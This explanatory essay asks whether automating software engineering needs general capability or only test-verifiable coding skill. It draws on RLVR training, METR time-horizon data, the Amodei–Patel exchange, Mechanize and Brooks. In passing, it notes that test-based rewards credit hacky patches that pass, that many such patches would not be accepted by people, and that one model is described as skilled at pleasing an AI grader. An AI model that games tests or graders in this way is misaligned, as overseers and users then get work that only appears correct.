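# Does automating software engineering take general capability, or only verifiable coding skill?

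## The question and the training method behind it

AI systems built on language models now do a good part of the work of designing, writing, testing and maintaining software. They have advanced further in this work than in most office work, largely because code is easy to check by running tests that pass or fail. Forecasters disagree about whether skill at checkable coding is enough to automate a software engineer's whole job. Engineers also write design documents, work out what customers want and review one another's changes, and there is no pass-or-fail test for these tasks.

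The disagreement surfaced in a short exchange on 13 February 2026 between the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported on the interview the next day, and Patel published the transcript as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei said that he was very confident about tasks whose results someone can verify, and that models would do coding from end to end within one or two years. His doubts concerned work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Patel replied that a model good only at verifiable work might not automate software engineering at all, since part of Amodei's own work as a software engineer, loosely speaking, is writing long memos about his grand vision. Amodei answered that those memos are the company's work, not the engineer's. He said the engineer's job does include design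 documents, which explain what the team will build and why before anyone writes the code, and that models were already "pretty good at writing comments", the notes in code that explain it to readers.

This leaves open which work counts as software engineering and whether skill at verifiable work is enough to do it. Amodei's reply narrows the job but still includes design documents, which no test suite grades. His forecast therefore still depends on skill carrying over from verifiable work to the rest of the job, which he says is already happening. His boundary is also not very firm. A few minutes later he listed "writing memos" among the end-to-end engineering tasks that models will take over, alongside compiling code and setting up clusters of machines, though he may have meant a simpler kind of memo.

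### How a coding model learns

A coding model starts out as a general language model. In the first phase, pretraining, the developer feeds it trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) of text, including public code, and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. The adjustments lower the average of −log p(next token | earlier tokens), which means the model gradually gets better at predicting each token from the ones before it. From this it learns programming languages and a good deal about how people write specifications, bug reports and memos. But pretraining only trains the model to continue text, which is different from completing a task.

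Reinforcement learning comes on top of that. The model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Amodei distinguishes the objective rewards available in mathematics and coding from more subjective ones, such as those that come from human ratings. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, uses the objective kind. For code its aim fits on one line:

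maximise E[ r(x, y) ] over tasks x and attempts y, where r(x, y) = 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

Here x comes from a large collection of tasks, y comes from the model, and E stands for the average. Since r is always 0 or 1, its average is the model's pass rate.

The steps can be illustrated with an invented bug in a calendar library, where a function that adds years to a date crashes when a user adds one year to 29 February 2024. The example has the same parts that *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes for SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real bugs from the code-hosting site GitHub. The task x consists of the user's bug report and a snapshot of the library from before the fix, in an environment where the code can run. The training program also holds tests that the model does not see. One covers the leap-day case and fails on the old code. The others come from the library's existing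 suite and must keep passing.

An attempt y is everything the model does in response. It searches for the function, writes a short script that reproduces the crash, edits the file, runs the script again and submits a patch, which is a list of changed lines. The training program runs the model several times, say eight, and the attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random.

Then the program applies each patch to a clean copy of the library and runs the tests. One patch stops the crash by returning nothing instead of a date, so it fails the leap-day test. Another handles the leap day correctly but breaks subtraction of years. If two of the eight patches pass every test, those two score 1 and the other six score 0.

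To update the weights, a common method compares each attempt's score r with the group average, here 0.25. Passing attempts score 0.75 above the average and failing ones 0.25 below. The program then shifts the weights along the average of (r − 0.25) ∇ log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to attempt y. This makes every step in a passing attempt a little more likely next time and every step in a failing attempt a little less likely. Over many bugs, the model picks up habits that tend to lead to passing tests, such as reproducing the crash before changing the code, without being shown a correct fix.

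If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from this bug. The method also doesn't distinguish between passing attempts. A tidy two-line repair and a pasted copy of the whole function with an exception for the year 2024 would both score 1.

Researchers have tried to restore some of the lost information. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the model compare pairs of its own attempts at the same task with the same test result and judge which showed better debugging. Attempts earned a small bonus based on these judgments, but never enough to lift a failing attempt above a passing one. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a related method, which uses a written list of criteria to choose among attempts for further training. Wu and colleagues report consistent gains on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live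 with two sizes of the open model Qwen3. Because these benchmarks also use tests to decide success, the gains are evidence that finer grading helps a model pass tests, but little evidence about whether a maintainer would want the code. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that people would not have accepted many of the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests.

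### Three meanings of "verifiable"

The leap-day bug is verifiable in training because the company that trains the model holds the tests. When a customer reports a new bug after the model is on sale, no hidden test exists for it. The model can write its own test, but it first has to decide what the right answer is, which the hidden test defined in training. For the leap-day bug, it would have to decide whether one year after 29 February 2024 is 28 February or 1 March.

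The model can also verify some work while doing it. Suppose the job is to replace an old program with a faster one that produces the same output. The old program supplies the correct answers, so the model can compare the two on any number of inputs, fix any mismatch and run the comparison again.

Other work can be checked only by asking people or by waiting to see how it turns out. A reviewer can say today whether the calendar library's new design looks sensible, but whether it is a good design will become clear only in two years, when someone has to extend it.

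People who argue about "verifiable" coding often mix up these meanings, and the difference is probably large. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted tasks in much this way in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (spring 2026). He calls software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas ESNI tasks. A model can build a test suite for these tasks and then spend enormous effort improving its work against it. It still makes bad decisions, but few are fatal because the tests expose them and it tries again. Greenblatt thinks the drop in performance from tasks the model can check itself to tasks only its trainers can check is much larger than the further drop to tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

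Greenblatt quantifies this using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. He guessed that the best public models of March 2026 had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on ESNI tasks. That is around 20 times longer than their horizon on METR's own tasks, whereas he had expected it to be about four times longer. METR also scores its tasks automatically, so automatic scoring alone does not explain the difference. Greenblatt attributes most of it to how easily the model can check its own work and improve it in small steps, and to the kind of task that remains unsolved in METR's suite.

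The estimate is uncertain and draws partly on his own trials. These included two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 person-years, on which he judged that the AI did 3 to 12 months of useful work, with low code quality. He has not said what the projects were, so outsiders cannot repeat the trials. But if he is even roughly right, RLVR is only part of why models do so well at code. The rest comes from being able to check their work and retry during a task. An engineer's task may not allow that, even when a company could build a grader for it.

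### Why forecasters care

If verifiable skill is enough, AI companies can automate software engineering well before any system has general capability, meaning competence across the whole range of work done at a computer. Amodei's forecasts fit this pattern. He expects end-to-end coding in one or two years, and is 90% confident of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten. If the job requires general capability, the two will arrive together, and rising scores on coding tests are a poor guide to when. The order also matters because software engineers build AI systems, so automating their work could speed up later AI development. Greenblatt raised his probability that AI research and development will be fully automatic by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, largely because of what he had seen on easily verified tasks, though he thinks not much of that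 research is itself an ESNI task.

On 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR reported that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, along with its estimate that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) includes the reaction of Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He wrote that the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors at a growing pace, seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, and METR warned that the index behind the figure covers tasks that are easy to verify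 and may overstate the real gain. How alarming the figure is depends a good deal on how far skill at such tasks carries over to other work.

### Coding ability in late 2026

The usual measure is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure, which is to time human experts on each task, run the model on it repeatedly, fit a curve of the model's success rate against human time, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The 80% time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, is about four hours.

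METR now marks time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. Of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. These evaluations add much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, while work that needs judgement lags behind coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

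Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI said in November that its agents complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also breaks the results down by type of work. The agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25% when writing code for the systems that run and serve models, which is plainly software engineering. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so the rise since March is not a pure measure of skill.

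The writer Ramez Naam uses such company data to attack the benchmark itself in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment in the models' favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's curve gives horizons 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and by Naam's account a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full tenfold difference still leaves a gap of three or four times, which fits his view that real work is messier than anything a program can score.

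The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he found that it could solve extremely hard problems but was bad at working out what the user wanted. He also thought it was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly.

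## The case that verifiable coding skill is enough

Amodei's forecast of end-to-end coding within one or two years does not require models to become good at everything. He saw no way it could take ten. Even over the long run, the little doubt he had was about work that is hard to verify, such as making a fundamental discovery like the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He considered software engineering verifiable.

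Patel took this as a sign that Amodei did not really believe his models generalise. Amodei denied it. He said the transfer he already saw from verifiable to unverifiable work made him almost sure of the rest, and that on software engineering he was "making much weaker claims here than I believe". If he was wrong, he said, models would still do all the verifiable work and many other things, but not everything.

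Amodei believes that training on verifiable tasks will make models good at nearly everything. Even if it doesn't, he expects them to be able to do a software engineer's job. Only the second claim answers Patel's objection, which was about a world where skills transfer weakly from verifiable tasks to others. Because that claim doesn't rely on strong transfer, it depends on the job requiring little beyond verifiable skills.

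### The argument in four steps

Amodei made his points in passing, over a few minutes of conversation. Put in order, they come to this:

1. The software engineer's job is narrower than everything an engineer writes. Memos about the company's direction belong to the company.
2. Most of what remains is verifiable, or breaks down into pieces that are.
3. Models already do the rest well enough. Comments and ordinary design documents resemble a great many texts that the models read in pretraining.
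4. So models lack only more skill at verifiable work, and further RLVR will supply it.

Amodei said that models were good at writing comments, but he didn't say where they had learned to do it, so the explanation in step 3 is an addition. They probably learned this in pretraining, because public code comes with comments, change notes and design discussions.

Mowshowitz, who put his agreement with Amodei here at 90%, thinks people underestimate how much is verifiable. He argues that the class also includes every subcomponent that a verifiable task needs, and then the combinations of those subcomponents. This supports step 2, which can look doubtful because so much of an engineer's day produces nothing that a program could grade. To get a large new feature through its tests, for example, a model has to work out what the request means, read unfamiliar code, choose an approach and notice when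 the approach is failing. No program grades these skills separately, but a model that lacks them fails the tests more often, so training on the final result improves them too.

This works only as far as the final result depends on the subcomponent. A confusing plan that still leads to working code gets full marks, as the pasted function did in the leap-day example. A trainer could reduce this problem by making the task longer. For example, the model could build ten features in a row on top of its own code, so that an awkward design in the second feature causes failures in the eighth. Tests would then measure some of what people call judgement. But each score would take far more computing, and programs usually gain many more than ten features over their lifetime.

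Some engineers add that software already has unusually many checks. *Programming Is Real Engineering, And AI Proves It* is by a programmer who started work in 1997, when very few of today's safeguards were in place. A normal project now has automatic tests, both of single functions and of the parts working together. It has types, which are labels that stop a program from, say, adding a price to a date. It also has version control, which records every change so that anyone can undo it, and ways to run a proposed change on a trial copy of the system. The programmer compares an AI agent's work to bowling with bumpers, because failed tests and error messages keep correcting the agent until it reaches a good result, and without them it would soon go wrong.

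Other kinds of engineers would have as many checks as programmers if they could, but trying out a bridge means building one, while programmers can run a new design within minutes of writing it. Checks in software also accumulate. One programmer who admits to being bad with details copes by turning each one they notice into a test or a type that checks it from then on.

Tests and types show the agent that it has made a mistake. Version control and staged release, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of its customers first, make mistakes easy to undo. Together, these tools allow the cycle of trying, checking and retrying that Greenblatt thinks explains much of the models' strength on easily verified software. But somebody had to notice each detail before they could write a test for it.

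### Adding a payment method to a shop's website

A hypothetical software job shows which steps each premise covers. The owner of a small online shop that takes card payments wants to accept bank transfers too.

| Step | How anyone knows it is right | What covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to offer bank transfers, and choose a payment company | Sales and fees over the following months | Premise 1: the owner decides, not the engineer |
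| Ask the owner what should happen with refunds and failed payments | The owner agrees that this is what the shop wants | Premise 3: the model knows the usual questions |
| Write a one-page design document | A colleague finds it sensible | Premise 3: the model has read many like it |
| Write the code that takes and records the payment | Tests against the payment company's practice system, which moves no real money | Premise 2: a program can check it |
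| Keep card payments working | The shop's existing tests still pass | Premise 2: a program can check it |
| Write comments and a help page for staff | Readers understand them | Premise 3: the model has read many like them |
| Release to 1% of customers, then to everyone | Error rates and completed orders stay normal | Premise 2: a program can watch the numbers |

The coding fits the argument very well because the model can check that a successful payment marks the order as paid, a failed one leaves the basket intact, a duplicate notification does not count the money twice, and a refund returns the exact amount. If each attempt has a 50% chance of passing and the tests are reliable, five independent attempts give a 97% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.5⁵).

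Retrying like this doesn't work for the ungraded steps, because nothing shows the model which attempt was right. If it handles each of the three (the questions, the design document and the written explanations) correctly nine times out of ten, it gets all three right in only 73% of jobs (0.9³). The numbers are made up and real steps are not independent, but on these figures a model that never wrote a bug would still make a mistake in more than a quarter of its jobs, and more RLVR on code would not help with those mistakes.

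The line around the engineer's job is also harder to draw than it looks in the table. Suppose some transfers take two days to arrive, and a customer has used one to order the last pair of boots. The shop can hold the boots for two days or sell them to the next person who pays by card. That is for the owner to decide, so under premise 1 it falls outside the engineer's job. But the owner doesn't know there is anything to decide. The question comes up only when the engineer reads the payment company's manual with the shop's stock system in mind.

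A model that misses the question may treat an order as paid as soon as the customer returns from the bank's page. It will then write tests based on the same assumption, so the code will pass. The staged release will also look normal, until the shop's accounts don't add up at the end of the month.

Defenders of the argument can plausibly reply that a model will often raise the hazard of late payment without prompting, because programmers have described it in many manuals and forum posts. But the job then succeeds because of knowledge about shops, banks and customers, which the model did not get from passing tests.

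### How much general ability is enough

Premise 3 therefore relies on general ability. The model uses it to interpret the owner's request, infer what she has forgotten to mention and explain the result to her staff. A system trained by RLVR alone, if anyone could build one, might learn to pass tests but could not work out what the owner wanted. So even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that automating the job needs no general ability beyond what models already have from pretraining, not that narrow coding skill would be enough.

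If verifiable coding skill is enough, AI companies could automate software engineering by doing more of a kind of training they already know how to do, and scores on verifiable tasks would be a fair guide to when that will happen.

How much design skill is enough depends on the size of the job. The design document for a payment method takes a page, and a bad one leads to a few days of rework. As RLVR lets models take on projects that last several months, they will have to write design documents that specify how dozens of parts fit together, and a mistake may stay hidden until a lot of code depends on it. Pretraining supplied enough skill for the one-page document, but that is only weak evidence that it supplied enough for the larger one. If the models' design skill grows along with their coding skill, then coding skill is transferring to design, and Amodei no longer needs the fallback.

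This problem may matter less if a company can replace a bad design for the cost of some computing, because getting the design right the first time is then less important. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said in August that Anthropic's model Opus 5 had rewritten a codebase from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days after a single instruction. Huxiu's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny：Opus 5可连续运行数周，编程正在被解决* (2026) also reports a second rewrite, into Swift, that had been running for more than two weeks. The argument is strongest when the new program's output can be checked against the old one's, and weaker once customers' data and other companies' software depend on the old design.

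### Who else makes the case

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supports part of the argument. At Davos in January 2026, in a conversation with Amodei released as a World Economic Forum podcast, he said that coding and mathematics were easier to automate than natural science, partly because their output is verifiable. A chemist may have to run an experiment to check a prediction. But Hassabis thought that coming up with a question was much harder than answering an existing one, and that AI might lack one or two ingredients needed to do it.

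The strongest support comes from inside Anthropic, which sells coding agents and so has an interest in the answer. Cherny said in August that coding was close to solved for most development work. Huxiu reports that Anthropic has 20 to 30 automatic routines that run daily to remove dead code, add missing tests and merge duplicated parts, and that they are gradually taking over maintenance. Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code team, is quoted as saying that "Coding is no longer the bottleneck" (Richmond, 2026, *Anthropic Technical Expert*).

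These remarks support the claim that models can do the verifiable part of the job, but they fit less well with Amodei's narrow view of it. In a February interview covered by Munis (2026) in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*, Cherny said the fun part of his work was figuring out what to build, talking to users and thinking about big systems. According to Infobae's *El creador de Claude Code prevé que los empleos de ingeniero* (2026), he told CNN in November that people who still call themselves software engineers will work with designers and decide what gets built. Cherny therefore treats deciding what to build as central to the job, while Amodei's argument leaves such decisions to the company.

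Anthropic as a company draws the same line as Cherny. According to its *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Claude can work out a method when people supply the goal, but large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose, in both engineering and research. The company suggests that this taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire. It reports that its engineers said something similar in an internal survey. They keep tasks that call for taste for themselves, but which tasks those are changes as models improve. That may well be right, but it is an argument for transfer or new kinds of training, which the fallback was supposed to do without.

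Amodei has also separated coding from the rest of the job, telling the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that coding would be automated first and then "the broader task of software engineering". Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO said ‘coding is going away’, now it’s hiring 434 engineers* paraphrases him as saying that architecture, design for users and critical decisions are still human work. If models already did everything except the coding well enough, coding and the broader task would be automated at the same time. A delay between them suggests that something else is missing, or that companies need time to reorganise.

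### Forecasts that have come due

Some of the dates in Amodei's forecasts have passed. In March 2025 he expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months and thought it might write essentially all of it by about March 2026. In late 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt concluded that the 90% forecast had not come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. Amodei told Patel that it had come true at Anthropic and for many people using its models. Anthropic reported in June that Claude had written "more than 80%" of the company's merged code by May 2026. That figure is consistent with Amodei's claim, because it is a minimum and merged code excludes throwaway scripts, but it doesn't show that AI was writing essentially all of the code.

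The share of code lines written by AI is a poor measure of automation. Greenblatt notes that Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups of only 20 to 40% when Claude probably already wrote most of the code they committed. Amodei also calls this share a very weak criterion, the lowest of his milestones. In the same interview, he put the total speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20%.

His forecast at Davos addressed the question much more directly. He said that "we might be six to 12 months away" from models doing most or all of what software engineers do end to end. That period began in July 2026 and ends in January 2027. A few weeks later, he gave Patel a forecast of one or two years, which runs until February 2028. He may have given his best guess at Davos and a date he was very confident of to Patel, rather than retreating from his earlier forecast.

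With about two months of the Davos window left, there is a case for "most", at least at Anthropic, but "all" looks out of reach. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the agents employees direct interactively worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Hiring managers had begun to put more weight on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise and implementation.

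Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* gives two more figures from the study. Agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, and the share of sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The 80% figure is a poor measure of how much help agents need, because an agent may be waiting only because its user is away. The growth in supervision is better evidence that models still need people to direct them. Anthropic's technical teams kept growing, although the share of juniors among new technical hires fell from 27% to 9% between January 2025 and June 2026. Astera's *В Anthropic доля начинающих технических специалистов снизилась до 9%* notes that the study could not establish that AI caused the fall.

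Cherny's best-known forecast is too vague to settle much. In February he said that the title "software engineer" would start to go away by the end of the year. He also said he had not edited a line of code by hand since November 2025, though he still checked what Claude wrote. In November 2026 the title was still in use, and he told CNN that he couldn't predict how long the change would take. iDNES.cz's *Muž, který naučil AI programovat. Boris Cherny z Anthropicu mění práci lidí* quotes him as saying that the title might stay after all but cover a much broader job.

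Greenblatt's checkpoints are more useful. Anthropic officially predicted in 2025 that "powerful AI", at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would arrive by early 2027. Greenblatt put the chance of this at about 6% and worked out what would have to happen first. By September 2026, AI would have to complete most of the engineering tasks inside an AI company that take a person many months, and research engineers would have to work about five times faster. By October or November, AI would have to usually manage huge projects that are easy to check, such as writing a new Rust compiler from scratch. By December, it would have to fully automate research engineering.

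Not all of Greenblatt's forecasts have been accurate. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. But his checkpoints distinguish well between easily checked projects and everyday tasks. The 11-day rewrite and Greenblatt's own trials suggest that models are close to the schedule on easily checked projects. They are far behind it on everyday tasks, if OpenAI's November figure of 35% for research tasks of four to eight hours is representative of other companies. Unfamiliar codebases may explain part of that gap, but it is still hard to reconcile with the premise that models already did the rest of the job well enough.

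## The case that the whole job takes general capability

Patel told Amodei that people get better both at tasks whose results can be checked and at tasks whose results can't, and that a split in progress between the two "doesn't seem like how humans get better". Engineers, for example, improve at debugging, where running the program shows whether a fix worked, and also at explaining a plan or choosing between two designs, where no test gives the answer. A model that improves mainly on work a program can grade would lack an ability that people have and that engineers use every day.

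Patel also found it odd that models need so much training to use ordinary tools. Loosely paraphrasing Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, he said that a system with the core of human learning could learn Excel or a web browser without billions of dollars of data and computing or specially built practice environments. Amodei replied that pretraining falls somewhere between human evolution and human learning. People are born with brains that evolution has already shaped, while a model starts from random numbers and so needs far more practice to reach the same skill.

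If Amodei is right, we can infer little about what a trained model can do from how it learned. Patel's comparison shows that models and people learn differently, but it doesn't show that the trained model is bad at ungraded work. We can only find that out by examining the work. People also need feedback to learn design, and engineers get it from their colleagues' objections and from living with their own designs for years. But Patel is still right that if training improves graded work much faster than ungraded work, ungraded work will increasingly limit what a model can do alone.

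### Among the first jobs and the last

The startup Mechanize has made the fullest version of the case. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) noted that AI already did better than most engineers on narrow coding tasks, yet anyone who worked with a coding agent had to supervise it very closely. They concluded that models lacked some of engineers' core abilities.

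They consider software engineering fully automated only when technology companies no longer need anyone with expertise in it. They think this requires a drop-in remote worker, an AI system that can take over a remote job as a new hire would. It would have to handle nearly every responsibility a person could carry out at a computer.

Automating this one profession takes such broad capability, they argue, because engineers move to whatever work AI can't yet do. As AI takes over writing code, engineers spend more time deciding what an application should cover, planning features, testing and coordinating teams. Later they might become product managers or executives, until AI can do those jobs too. Software engineering could therefore be "one of the first, yet also one of the last" white-collar jobs to go, because AI takes over some of its tasks very early and the rest only after taking over a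 large share of other office work.

Much of this conclusion follows from how Mechanize defines full automation. Suppose a company employs 100 engineers, and AI takes over everything except the work of three, who talk to customers and choose what to build. By Mechanize's definition, the company has not fully automated software engineering, because it still needs those three for their expertise. Most people would say it very nearly has. The three may also now be product managers, since many companies count choosing what to build as product management. In that case, the company has fully automated software engineering.

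Erdil and colleagues blame missing data rather than the training method, though they accept that the method is much less efficient than the human brain. They compare the situation to training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on all the text available in 1980. There would have been far too little text, even with enough computing power. They even appeal to *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Sutton himself argues that general methods with a lot of computing power beat methods designed by hand.

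Under their plan, a company first trains the model on recordings of professionals at work, so that it succeeds often enough to learn from rewards, and then uses reinforcement learning in environments that resemble a real workplace. The environments of 2025 did not resemble one. Erdil and colleagues compared training in them to learning the job with no internet access, a version of the messaging program Slack without search, and at most two coworkers. They expected richer and more varied environments to produce more general abilities, much as more varied text had done in pretraining.

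Amodei has nearly the same theory. He told Patel that GPT-1, which was trained on a narrow set of texts, did not generalise well, and that GPT-2 began to after training on a broad sample of the internet. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same pattern. So he and Mechanize disagree less about how models learn than about how much of the job is left and how hard it will be to grade. Erdil and colleagues named several parts of the job that were difficult to grade automatically, such as following a customer's open-ended instructions.

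Mechanize's diagnosis calls for caution because the company sells AI companies the training environments it says are in short supply. It also lists Patel among its investors, so the two best-known sources of this case are not independent. A post published by Redwood Research mostly dismisses the idea that better environments will push progress above its existing trend. It allows that a breakthrough in making them could do so, but predicts a reasonably steady pace by default.

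In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) relayed reports that Google was negotiating to license some of Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff. Google had completed the hiring deal by 12 September, and Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which cites Business Insider. The proposed price suggests that Google thinks good environments matter, but it is not evidence that they produce general capability.

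Mechanize's more recent work shows how hard it is to build an environment for the parts of the job that Mechanize says are missing. In *Introducing GBA Eval*, Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu (2026) had models write a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. The grader plays recorded button presses on the model's program and on a trusted one, then compares the picture frame by frame. They report that models score quite well on tasks of moderate complexity when the grading is fair, but they don't claim that this task measures all of software engineering.

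They also criticise benchmarks whose vague instructions force a model to guess what the tester wants. They write that guessing someone's intent is important but is a different ability from completing the task. Separating the two makes sense in a benchmark, but working out what a vague request means is often most of an engineer's task, and there is no trusted copy of a new product to compare the result with. In an undated job advert, *Software Engineer*, Mechanize tells applicants that models still fail at the "judgment-heavy parts" of the work.

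### Brooks on deciding what to build

The idea that writing code is the easier part is much older than language models. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, divided the difficulties of software into two kinds. Accidental difficulties, by which he meant incidental ones, come from expressing a solution to a computer, for example in an awkward programming language or on a slow machine. Essential difficulties come from deciding what data the software must hold, how the data are related, and what the software must do in every case. With the leap-day bug, editing the function is accidental work, and deciding which date is right is essential.

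Brooks thought the essential part was the harder one. "The hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it", he wrote. He backed this with some arithmetic. If accidental work takes a share *a* of the total time, then removing all of it makes the job

1 / (1 − a)

times faster. When half the time is accidental, a tool that eliminates it doubles an engineer's speed. A tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least 0.9, and Brooks doubted that nine-tenths of the work in his day was still accidental. It may once have been close. He reports that most observers credited high-level programming languages, which let people write "total = price + tax" instead of a series of machine instructions, with at least a fivefold gain. By the same formula, that means at least four-fifths of the earlier effort had disappeared. An industry can make a saving like that only once.

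Better programming languages don't remove the essential work, because much of it comes from outside the program. Brooks points out that software has to conform to institutions and other systems that different people designed at different times, without a common plan. A payroll program, for example, has to follow the tax rules even where they make no sense, and it has to change whenever the rules change.

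Brooks also considered checking programs by proving mathematically that they are correct. He objected that even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification, the exact statement of what it should do, and that arriving at a complete and consistent specification is the hardest part of the task. The hidden tests in an RLVR training task are likewise a partial specification that somebody else has already written, so a model that always passes them is excellent at solving problems that other people have stated.

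This is a serious argument for the general-capability side, but people often take it further than Brooks did. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade. The undated essay *The Specification Is the Work*, which applies his distinction to AI, says he argued that no single tool ever would. He also didn't argue that a machine could not do essential work. The AI he had in mind consisted mostly of expert systems, which follow rules drawn from interviews with specialists. He thought their biggest contribution would be to give inexperienced programmers the accumulated wisdom of the best ones. A language model that warns a shop owner about slow bank transfers is doing something like that, and it is doing essential work because the warning concerns what the software must do.

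Coding agents also make Brooks's own remedies easier to apply. He thought that clients could not completely specify a modern product until they had tried some versions of it, so he recommended building rough prototypes early. Agents can build prototypes very quickly, so the shop owner could try three working checkouts in an afternoon and notice that she dislikes how two of them handle refunds. Somebody still has to decide which versions are worth showing her and understand her reaction, but a poor first guess now wastes hours instead of months.

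### Must an engineer understand every field?

Brooks's view leads to a broader argument that automating software engineering would amount to automating nearly everything. Banks, hospitals, airlines and farms all use software. To state exactly what their programs must do, somebody has to understand lending, medicine, flying or irrigation. If writing that statement is the engineer's job, an AI that can replace any engineer must understand any field, which is close to general capability.

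The first half of the argument is well supported. *tl;dr* (Kang and Shaw, 2024) describes the 1993 crash of Lufthansa Flight 2904, which killed two people and injured 56. The plane's software allowed reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing, only when it detected that the plane was on the ground, based partly on whether the wheels were turning fast enough. On the wet runway the wheels slid over the water, and the plane ran off the end. Software that does exactly what its specification requires will pass every test based on that specification, so such tests would not have revealed the mistaken assumption about runways.

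Kang and Shaw also cite a National Academies study which found that bugs caused only 3% of software accidents. The rest came from poorly understood requirements and problems in how people used the software. Bugs probably cause a larger share of failures in ordinary software, which engineers test less thoroughly than safety-critical code, but the figure suggests that passing tests is far from enough to get a system right.

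The second half of the argument is weaker. Every field is relevant to some engineering job, but that doesn't mean every engineering job requires knowledge of every field. An engineer at a bank doesn't need to know anything about irrigation, and no human engineer knows every field. Replacing one engineer, or a thousand who do similar work, takes much less breadth of knowledge than replacing all engineers.

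How much general capability the job takes also depends heavily on the kind of software. *The Specification Is the Work* contrasts a to-do list app with the systems that large companies use to run their whole business. A model can often produce the app in one go because everyone already knows what such an app does. With the larger systems, departments disagree about how the company works, much of what they know is not written down, and the processes change during the project. Writing code was never the main difficulty there. A company could therefore fully automate the building of its simple apps and still need people to build the larger system.

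Breadth may even be what models are best at, since pretraining has given them more textbook knowledge of lending and medicine than any engineer has. Kang and Shaw have a better objection, which is that much of what an engineer needs is tacit knowledge that people have never written down. Public code, for example, mostly omits which designs the team rejected and why. They argue that there are no "zillions of pages" of text from which a model could learn this sort of judgement. If so, it is doubtful that models picked up enough design skill in pretraining. But some open projects publish their design proposals and arguments, so models have had at least some of this material.

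The engineer also may not have to supply the knowledge. Kang and Shaw describe a process in which developers check their assumptions with experts in the field. An engineer can ask a pilot, for example, what happens on a wet runway. But somebody has to think of the question, as with the shop's slow transfers, and Brooks observed that clients usually don't. The engineer therefore needs to understand enough to notice where an assumption might fail, which takes much less knowledge than a pilot has but more than coding skill.

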